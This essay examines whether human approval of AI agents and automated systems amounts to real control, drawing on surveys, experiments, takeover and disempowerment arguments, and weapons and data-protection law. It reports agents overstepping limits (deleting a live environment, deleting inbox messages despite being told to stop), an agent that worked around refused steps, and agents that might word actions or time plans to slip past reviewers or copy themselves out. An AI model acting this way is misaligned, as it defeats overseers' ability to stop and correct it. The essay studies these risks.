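Many developers who carefully review their coding agents' code still approve some of the agents' actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Good code review can't make up for this, because an action such as reading a secret file or sending data to another company may leave no trace in the code.

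Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers on safety-critical systems reported more unexamined approvals than others for six of the seven types of action. These results don't show that knowledge makes people careless, since those who approve freely may run into more problems and learn about them that way. But they give some reason to doubt that warning developers would make them review actions more closely.

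The same survey found that developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to look less closely at the requests that still reached them, even though there were fewer to check. All these answers come from volunteers describing their own habits.

### Rules that settle nothing

An alternative is to ask people to decide in advance, when they aren't in the middle of something else. The experiment on user-written policies tested this in August 2026 with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, appointments and a trip to the airport. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were part of the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

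Thirty-five of the participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. The share of overreach they stopped was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that answered a prompt for every action.

The rules failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed the decision until the prompt appeared. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that the assistant asked about, or 67%, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Only 15 overreaching actions went ahead because somebody had chosen "allow". For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions without interfering with any task, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 let the assistant read private messages.

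The 67% exaggerates the difference in one respect. People with firm objections chose "never" and so didn't see the prompts, which left a more permissive group to answer them. That can't explain the weaker protection overall, though, because the total includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they no longer needed to be careful. The experiment wasn't designed to test that, and no real money or messages were at stake. Participants said they felt in control under every arrangement, including the one that protected them least.

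### Watching instead of approving

The best argument for experienced users is that they supervise differently. Anthropic found in February 2026 that they approve actions automatically more often than newcomers but also interrupt the agent more often. The company argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed.

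The reasons for interrupting are less reassuring. When Anthropic had its own model classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the survey, 65% of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Users who interrupt more are certainly steering the agent, which is evidence that they are paying attention, but we can't infer from it how many dangerous commands they would stop. Nobody has run Anthropic's experiment on people who watch the agent. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more correction from any user.

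Watching works best against harm that develops slowly. If an agent starts rewriting the wrong part of a program, the user can notice and stop it, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before the user has read it. The agent may also work for longer than anyone will watch. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026.

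The case for watching an agent rather than approving its actions beforehand depends on how many of those actions can be undone. In a sample of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, Anthropic's model classified only 0.8% as irreversible. For most of the rest, a user who notices a mistake a minute late can still correct it, which favours watching. But 0.8% of that sample is about 8,000 actions, and a person can control those only by deciding before they happen.

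Interrupting an agent restrains it only if the agent stops. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies what goes wrong between people and agents, includes cases in which somebody recognises a problem and tries to stop the agent but does not regain control. The paper on user-written policies describes one such case, in which a safety researcher at Meta had instructed an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. For agents that hand work back to people, Hsu and colleagues would therefore measure how long the person takes to regain competent control and what the agent does in the meantime.

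People can also check what an agent did afterwards, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they log or audit their agents' actions. Without a record, a user who wasn't watching when an agent read a private file may never find out.

Some of the restraint comes from the agent itself. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses are useful, but they are hardly a check on the agent because they depend on its own judgment of when to stop.

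### Can a machine approve on a person's behalf?

If people stop so few dangerous commands, handing approval to a machine looks like an obvious improvement, but the result may no longer count as human control.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that people have to remain involved because only the user can say what the user wants. An instruction such as "fix this bug" leaves out a lot, some of which only the user knows. Suppose a biologist asks an agent to free some disk space, and it proposes to delete a folder called "old results". Her request covers deleting old files, but only she knows that the folder holds the only copy of two years of measurements. A more capable model would not know this either unless something on the computer revealed it.

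They also cite industry practice. Of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and by their count none relied on a model to infer what the user intended. That argument is weaker now, because Anthropic made its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August and announced the same change for most of its apps in October. The argument about missing information doesn't depend on what companies sell.

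On the other hand, a user who cares about what an agent does may get more control from a check that stops 89% of dangerous commands than from approving commands without reading them. This is consistent with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, which treats machines as part of the means by which people act. The user still chooses the task and can stop the work. She moves from being "in the loop", where she approves actions, to being "on the loop", where she supervises them, and the evidence suggests she was barely using the power to approve that she gives up.

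Anthropic's experiment can't show which of these positions is right, because the testers lacked the one advantage that Wang and colleagues claim for people. The environment was unfamiliar, and the testers had no folder of their own measurements to protect. On her own computer, the biologist might stop a deletion that any automated check would approve.

She would have to read the prompt first, though. Suppose only the user could recognise a share k of harmful actions, the automated check stops 89% of the others and none of these, and the user stops the same share of both kinds. A user who stops 13.6% of harmful actions stops more than the check does only if k is above about 85%. For a user who stops 60%, as people did when prompts were in plain language, the threshold is about a third. The case for human approval is therefore much stronger for people who review carefully than for people in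 general. Anthropic accepts this. In March it called the automated check "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves each action, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Wang and colleagues propose having a machine handle the clear cases and a person decide the rest. This also depends on how well the person decides. In the August experiment with the simulated assistant, a third group had a model that let routine actions through and referred doubtful ones to the user. The model referred all seven overreaching actions, and people approved 46% of those requests.

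Whether machine approval preserves human control seems to depend more on what the user knows about the machine than on the machine itself. A developer can approve nothing herself and still come close to meeting the tracing condition if she has read the check's miss rates, keeps the live database out of the agent's reach and leaves the remaining commands to the check. Another developer may have the check only because it became the default. If she assumes that it catches everything, while Anthropic assumes that she reviews the important changes herself, nobody reviews the commands it misses.

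## How do supervised systems become autonomous in practice, and what does that mean for AI risk?

The quiet benefits office could become the busy one over a few years through a series of small changes, each of which looks reasonable to the manager who makes it. Nobody would have to decide that the program should settle claims by itself, and the manual could still state that an officer decides every claim.

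A supervised program starts to become autonomous in practice once it has a good record. After the supplier fixes the fault with payslips, the clerk finds fewer mistakes and begins to read less closely. The number of proposals she returns then becomes a misleading measure of the program's reliability. Suppose 1% of proposals are still harmful and her detection rate falls from 90% to 14%. She now returns 1.4 harmful proposals in every thousand instead of nine. A manager who counts returns will conclude that the program has become more than six times as reliable, although it makes as many mistakes as before, and will see even less need for fifteen-minute reviews.

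A clean record is weak evidence about rare errors even when the clerk reads everything. If she checks 600 claims in a month and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.5%. At that rate, an office that handles 900 claims a day would get four or five of them wrong.

She has approved every unchanged renewal for a year, so the manager then makes an exception and lets the program process renewals without a click. This is a standing permission, like those that half of Claude Code's users have written for shell commands. With less work per claim, the office takes on claims from neighbouring districts, and when a colleague retires, the manager doesn't replace him. Tenants and landlords get used to receiving decisions within two days. By then, the office no longer has the staff to decide claims by hand, so refusing much of the program's output would leave people without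 their rent.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes the same drift with AI agents. As an agent proves useful, its operators review its work less critically, lose track of what it has done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. This finding is informed judgment rather than measurement, since it rests on published research and interviews with 14 experts. Some behavioural evidence also supports it. Anthropic found that the longest Claude Code sessions lengthened smoothly across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause and that users were probably also giving the agent more autonomy.

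The evidence for the separate steps comes from different workplaces, and supervised systems do not inevitably become autonomous in practice. Child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County kept overruling their program, but they had learned the job before they started using it.

### What happens to the reviewer's skill

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the standard account of why that matters. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial plants, where engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machinery and take over when it fails.

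Operators who have spent months only watching an automated process are out of practice. Skilled operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while unskilled ones make it swing back and forth around the target and can't easily tell whether a fault or their own corrections caused the swings. Operators also take over just when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

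Knowledge fades in a similar way. People quickly recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching can't replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. For example, a clerk who decided claims by hand for ten years can recognize an odd payslip, but a successor who has seen only the program's one-line summaries may not.

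Bainbridge also thought that the person who monitors a computer has "an impossible task". The organisation installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer works faster and weighs more factors than she can, she can't follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

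This argument is too pessimistic about some kinds of review. Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, as when the clerk compares one highlighted figure with a payslip, and a reviewer may have information the machine lacks. The argument applies best where the person and the machine have the same information and the machine uses it better.

Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. A manager looking for savings is likely to cut training for such a system because it hardly ever fails.

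### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarizes it as "oversight degrades the overseer". To supervise an agent, a user has to follow its plan, judge each step and foresee the consequences. Working with agents gives her fewer chances to look for evidence, doubt an answer or solve a problem herself, so she gradually loses the abilities that supervision requires.

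The paper then adds a step that was absent from Bainbridge's plants. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using signals such as user approval. A tired user approves whatever reads smoothly, and training that counts her approval as a success will favour agents that make approval easy. Suppose an agent could describe the same action as "tidy up old results" or as "permanently delete 4,000 files that have no backup", and users approve the first wording 95% of the time and the second 60%. Training on approvals would favour the first wording, leaving the next user less able to review the action. This can happen without any developer intending it or the agent wanting to deceive anyone.

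The evidence for the first part of the argument is uneven. Much of it concerns people who use AI to do a task rather than people who review an AI's work. For example, one study the paper cites found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Reduced connectivity while someone is getting help does not establish a lasting loss of ability.

Anthropic's testers did worse late in a session, but tiredness passes overnight and lost skill does not. And experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than newcomers do, especially, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, during complex tasks. If use simply pushed people out of the loop, they should interrupt less. (They may still not catch more harm.)

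A fairer test would follow the same reviewers for a year and plant errors throughout in the material they review. Half of them would also regularly do the underlying task without AI. If the paper's thesis is right, the share of planted errors caught would fall further in the other half.

Some people expect users to adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The paper responds that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that it will fail. The training loop seems more serious but also easier to prevent, because it operates only if a developer trusts raw approvals. The paper recommends checking those approvals against an independent measure of how well people reviewed.

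### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

This drift could happen at an AI company while it develops its next model. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate.

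Building a model involves writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains. A mistake that supervisors miss in this work can end up in the next model or in the tools staff use to test it.

The 26% figure measures who led the work, and is little evidence of whether the supervisors would have stopped a bad piece of it. Anthropic treats these as separate matters, since the same post proposes measuring how well people oversee its agents. If the total amount of work and the hours staff spent supervising Claude both stayed the same, each piece of Claude-led work got, on average, less than a twenty-sixth as much attention in August as in February. But researchers who no longer lead projects have more time to supervise them, so the real drop could be much smaller, or there may have been none.

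Better evidence would come from planting flaws in projects that Claude leads. A tester could let exam answers leak into the training data, or add code that quietly weakens a monitor, and count how many supervisors notice before anyone relies on the result. The tester would also need to count how many sound projects the supervisors stop. Another trial would halt Claude halfway through a project and ask the supervisor to explain the work so far and continue it, which would show whether she understands the work she has been approving.

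Outsiders would be more credible testers than the company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assesses part of Anthropic's August risk report. The reviewers worked only from the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it redacted nothing. Reviewers working this way can find gaps in the company's reasoning, but they can't observe a supervisor missing a planted flaw.

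Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, which would let them run such tests. Until someone publishes such results, "under human supervision" describes Claude's nominal autonomy, and its effective autonomy remains unknown.

### Loosening on a schedule

Utah has openly chosen to loosen supervision. In October 2026 it began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for acne (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

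*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample. So the system's nominal autonomy rises in publicly documented steps, and the system is limited to a narrow range of fairly low-risk treatments.

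The number of prescriptions reviewed is small for the level of confidence needed. A hundred prescriptions without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to 3%. If a physician in the last stage read, say, 20 prescriptions a week, an error that affected 1% of prescriptions would turn up in fewer than one week in five. That may well be acceptable for acne creams, but it would not be for a drug that can kill.

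Moving to the next stage after a fixed number of patients also makes sense only if physicians in the first stage really check the system's decisions. The same doubt applies to an earlier Utah pilot, in which a system from Doctronic has handled prescription renewals for chronic conditions since January 2026. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a similar schedule, with real-time review for 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000.

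Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system's decisions generally agreed with physicians' judgment in the first five months. But the sample was small, and the physicians were Doctronic's own. The state has started an independent review. Doctronic's Pavelle said that doctors were still in the loop but that "the AI is still doing all the work". That description could fit either careful review of a good system or rubber-stamping.

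A published schedule at least gives other people something to object to. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state to complain that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement too late. The board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) defended the pilot's safeguards and promised to involve the board more in vetting future ones. By October the state had added three more pilots, including one for pelvic-floor therapy plans, as ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports. The board did not get the suspension it wanted, but it could point to a document and a date. People in the benefits office have neither, because the change there doesn't happen on any single day.

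### Harm from systems with no goals of their own

Effective autonomy can lead to large accidents even when a system's aims don't conflict with its users'. Bollinger and colleagues describe a case from December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, given a routine bug to fix, deleted the live environment and rebuilt it, causing a 13-hour outage. They think the agent worked as designed.

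The size of such an accident depends on what the system can reach, how fast it acts and how long people take to stop it. A system with no aims beyond its task has no reason to hide a fault or resist being switched off, so most of these accidents end soon after somebody notices them. An accident of this kind would become a catastrophe only if it did irreversible damage before people stopped it, as a mistaken missile launch could, or if many systems running the same model failed at once.

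A slower kind of harm might never look like an accident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well partly because people act deliberately to keep them that way, such as by voting or boycotting a company. Another reason, which is easier to overlook, is that these systems need people to do the work.

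In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI does most of the work, that income no longer reaches workers by default, and they lose much of their influence over what firms produce. A government funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has less reason to care what its citizens want.

The benefits office is a small example of how automation might remove workers' power to resist a government's policies. When the office needed thirty clerks, they could strike, warn a newspaper about an unlawful policy or quietly refuse to apply a cruel one. If the government needs only one clerk to click "approve", it no longer depends on the other clerks' cooperation, even if the program decides every claim correctly.

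Kulveit and colleagues argue that the losses reinforce each other. Companies that maintain strict human oversight lose business to those that don't, for the same reason that trading firms drop slow checks. The winners can then use their wealth to influence the laws that might have restrained them. In a mild version, people stay comfortable but lose their influence over the economy. In a severe one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. All of this could happen without AI systems seeking power together, and even if each system did what its designers intended.

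The claim about competition holds only where oversight costs a firm more than it saves. Knight Capital had no working way to stop its trading software, so a more careful rival would have had the advantage on the morning of its losses. Markets are much less likely to reward oversight when the errors harm people outside the firm, such as patients whose insurer wrongly denies coverage.

Another objection, raised in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. Chip factories and data centres depend on working states and supply chains, so the disorder in a severe version might stall the technology causing it. This objection doesn't apply to the mild version, because the economy keeps growing in it.

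People can also have influence without working, as pensioners and shareholders do through voting and property rights. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that these rights have only existed in societies that needed most people's labour, and that nobody has seen how well they hold up in one that doesn't. That is a fair point, but it supports being uncertain more than it supports predicting that people will lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues make a reasonable case that people could lose influence gradually while every official procedure survives, but the claim that this would lead to extinction needs much more argument.

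### What a takeover argument needs besides

The argument that AI systems might seize control depends on four conditions: a system has aims that conflict with people's, gaining power or staying switched on would serve those aims, the system can plan and carry out steps that people would try to prevent, and it has an opportunity to do so. Rubber-stamping provides the opportunity, but it isn't evidence that the other three conditions hold.

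Bollinger and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent that escapes and gathers resources from one that slowly exceeds its role inside an institution that deployed it legitimately. In June 2026 they judged that current systems had not fully demonstrated the capabilities needed for the first, though the gap was narrowing rapidly, and that the second required no new capabilities.

A common reply to the takeover argument is that people will stay in the loop. The strength of this reply depends on how often reviewers catch harmful steps and what happens after they refuse one. Suppose an agent has to get ten harmful steps past a reviewer who has a 13.6% chance of stopping each one, the rate among Anthropic's testers. If her decisions are independent, all ten steps get through only 23% of the time. So even a poor reviewer gives some protection if a single refusal leads to an investigation and a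 shutdown.

In a second case, the agent needs only one success, such as copying itself to an outside server, and can try again after each refusal. A reviewer who stops 90% of attempts will let at least one of ten through 65% of the time. This is closer to what happened to the interviewee whose coding agent stopped asking after several refusals and carried on another way.

Both calculations also use detection rates that favor the reviewer, because they come from errors that no agent selected to get past her. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that an agent that could predict what its overseer was unlikely to inspect could choose its plans, explanations and timing accordingly. A reviewer who is good at catching accidental errors might be much worse at catching errors that an agent is trying to get past her.

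Keeping people in the loop rebuts the takeover argument only if those people would stop the steps that matter and then act on what they had found. Even then, it doesn't rebut the argument about gradual disempowerment, because every reviewer in a country could do her job well while people in general lost the bargaining power that came from being needed.

### Can people take the latitude back?

A better reply is that people granted this latitude and can withdraw it. The US military withdrew it from the Army's Patriot units after the F-18 shooting. Utah has made withdrawal fairly easy. Under its law, a participant that breaks its agreement can be removed immediately (FindLaw, *Utah Code Title 13. Commerce and Trade § 13-72-302. Regulatory mitigation agreements*). The permissions also expire after one to three years, according to Fierce Healthcare, so a pilot can't continue indefinitely just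 because nobody reconsiders it.

To withdraw in time, somebody must first notice the problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. The person who notices also needs the authority to act and a reason to use it. It must be possible to stop the system even if it resists, and to repair the damage already done. If rivals would gain from a pause, a firm or an army may also refuse to withdraw unless those rivals do too.

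When a system is switched off, somebody must be able to do its work, and an organisation can lose this ability long before it needs it. Suppose the busy benefits office discovers that its program gets 2% of its 900 daily claims wrong, or 18 a day. If the office switches the program off, its one clerk can properly decide 30 claims a day, and the other 870 have to wait. After twenty working days, 17,400 households would be waiting for a decision, so the manager could reasonably leave the faulty program running. With ten trained clerks, 600 claims a day would still have to wait. Thirty clerks could decide them all, but keeping that many would mean the program had saved no staff. The office would do better if it knew which claims the fault affected and could hand only those back to staff.

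Bainbridge mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She uses this example to show how much skill matters to people. It also shows that the operators could take back control whenever they liked, because they still knew how to run the plant.

Anthropic is probably in a similar position for now. People led more than 99% of its research in February 2026, and most of them presumably still work there, so they could take back the work that Claude leads, though it would go more slowly. Researchers who join later and have only supervised Claude may not be able to take over that work.

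## What do laws and treaty talks require of human control?

Laws and policies on automated systems often require a person to take part in a decision, or apply only where nobody does. How much they protect people depends on what counts as taking part. If a rule allows the busy benefits office to give its clerk thirty seconds per claim, it requires only a signature and does not reduce the program's effective autonomy.

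Another weakness of rules that apply only to machines acting alone is that an organisation can escape them by adding a person who approves everything. Most of the proposed rules on weapons have this loophole. European data protection law once seemed to have it too, until regulators and courts narrowed it.

### The law of war and the Pentagon's directive

No treaty deals specifically with lethal autonomous weapons, and such weapons are not unlawful in themselves, according to *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a research paper the German Bundestag produced for one of its members. The general law of war still applies, so armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions before they attack.

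One of those precautions, set out in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, is to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. An officer who approves a target list with little or no checking breaks this rule if a proper check was feasible, whether software or a colleague drew up the list. But judging what was feasible requires knowing what the officer could see and how long she had, and those facts are still secret in the case of the school at Minab.

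The United States also has its own policy, Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The American delegation told other governments in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible word, and that the right level can differ between weapons and kinds of warfare. People can exercise this judgment before they switch a weapon on, so the directive doesn't require anyone to approve each target.

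A system could satisfy that sentence even if its operator only rubber-stamps its proposals. The hypothetical captain can reject any target her program proposes, so its design lets her use her judgment, even though she can't tell drainage pipes from rocket launchers. Other parts of the directive are stricter, calling for realistic testing, trained operators and an interface those operators can readily understand. A test on roads with civilian lorries might well have exposed the program's fault.

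The directive's most demanding check requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before anyone uses it. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, don't need this review. The captain's system would probably count as semi-autonomous because she approves every strike. Adding an approval step can therefore exempt a weapon from the review, however little control that step gives the operator.

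The directive is also only a policy, so the government can rewrite it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Chinese news agency report on a Washington Post investigation.

### Can a supplier set the limit instead?

Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

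Courts have so far disagreed about this. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

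The assurance on weapons would have done little to prevent rubber-stamping. In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely. Under that description, an officer who approved strikes from a list Claude had helped compile would still be in the loop, however quickly she approved them.

The government has a reasonable argument that a private company shouldn't decide how a country fights, because it doesn't answer to voters. If that is right, the limits have to come from public rules. The main American rule is the directive that the Pentagon is now rewriting.

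### The experts' text in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on the elements of a possible new instrument.

The draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), records provisional agreement that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use of these weapons lawful. States should secure it through measures that include the following:

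- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- The people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements.
- The weapon can't significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy or neutralise itself.
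- It operates only within a defined perimeter and against military objects.

Someone who approved an attack without thinking would fail the first measure, which requires an actual assessment. The commander who switches on a system for an hour in the desert could meet all five measures without approving any individual strike. The draft thus comes closer to requiring control across the whole military process than to requiring a person to approve each strike. It also calls for understandable interfaces, training, and steps to prevent automation bias "as much as possible".

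But most of these measures are things states "should" do, and "context-appropriate" leaves nearly as much open as the Pentagon's "appropriate". In September 2025, the delegations were still debating what the phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The firmest wording prohibits using a weapon if people can't anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. Careless approval wouldn't help an army comply, because it doesn't make those effects easier to anticipate.

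#### Changes on the last day

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Agreement had been in doubt that day because of opposition from the United States and Russia (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). The two countries then had several safeguards removed, according to the Washington Post, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks (cited in NV, 2026, *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement on AI*).

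Tan lists three of the deleted passages, which required the systems to operate predictably and reliably, users to consider ethics, and people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. The changes came in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and no outside observers. The American and Russian delegations each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

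The third deletion matters most for human control, and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) opens with it. The deleted passage concerned the step at which officers in Gaza reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name. It would still have needed to define "review", since an army could have called those 20 seconds a review. Tan's list, which is not exhaustive, doesn't include the general requirement for context-appropriate judgement and control.

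Human Rights Watch, which supports a treaty, still judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report gave states enough of a foundation to start negotiating, though it didn't fully reflect the UN group's progress.

#### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

The final report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Aurel Sari's post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) on EJIL:Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, examines this wording.

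Clicking "approve" is arguably an intervention. If so, a weapon that can't fire without that click falls outside the definition, and the report's safeguards don't apply to it. But the definition depends on what a system can do, so a weapon with an automatic mode, such as the Patriot, would presumably meet it even when its crew authorised every shot.

Sari worries more that the definition may be too wide. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The final wording requires only that the components operate together. The chair of the talks said the two wordings mean the same thing, but Sari doubts it.

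A component of a network of sensors and programs that is not itself a weapon might now count as part of one because it could supply an autonomous weapon with targets. It might then need the legal review that the 1977 protocol requires for new weapons, though Sari thinks it is unclear whether governments intended this. On this reading, the rules could cover a targeting program like Maven if it can pass targets straight to an autonomous weapon, but they would still not cover it if it passes targets only to an officer who approves them without reading them.

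### The Red Cross proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, wants binding rules that depend less on anyone's judgment. According to the Bundestag paper, these rules would ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits on their targets, area, duration, scale and situations of use. The ICRC (2026) published a working paper in August on what a treaty should contain.

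Under these rules, the desert commander could send her system against empty launchers but not against soldiers, however well she understood the system. The limits would also be easier to verify than a standard of judgment. An investigator can compare a weapon's settings with the permitted area and duration, but can't tell from a log of approvals whether anyone thought about them.

The proposals share the other texts' main gap, however. They concern weapons that select and attack targets without a person, so they don't cover an officer working from a machine's list. In a statement to the UN Security Council on 24 November, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, set out a wider principle that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the fighting beyond human control. That principle would cover such an officer, but it is not yet a rule.

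### The votes and the November conference

In the UN General Assembly's First Committee, its disarmament committee, 163 countries voted on 29 October 2026 for a resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, and nine abstained. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). India did not vote against it, although *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Lex International, a Geneva-based funder that supports Løvold's newsletter, had listed India among the main opponents of negotiations.

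States find it easier to vote for an instrument than to agree to a binding one. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts far fewer supporters of a binding instrument than there were votes for an instrument in general. The Convention also works by consensus, so any determined opponent can block a decision.

Before the Convention's review conference in November, Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of its committees, proposed a compromise on timing. States would negotiate for 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and finish a draft protocol by the end of that period. A group of seven countries from several regions wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027. The United States and Russia had earlier made clear that they preferred open-ended discussions leading to voluntary guidelines.

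Several European governments took the opposite position. Norway wanted a strong mandate for prohibitions and regulations and, with Ireland and Brazil, was leading the effort to start negotiations. Belgium warned that failure would weaken confidence in the Convention.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a mandate for experts to draft an instrument within two years. States left open whether it will be legally binding. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that campaigners considered it the lowest common denominator, and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

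The drafters therefore still have time to deal with approval that means nothing. Nearly 100 countries favoured a ban that Ziegler describes as covering weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order to fire. The captain gives that order every time, so a ban in those words would not affect her army.

### Decisions based "solely" on a machine

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) poses the same difficulty in civilian life. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person explicitly consents to. Read literally, "solely" would exempt the busy benefits office, because a clerk clicks on every claim.

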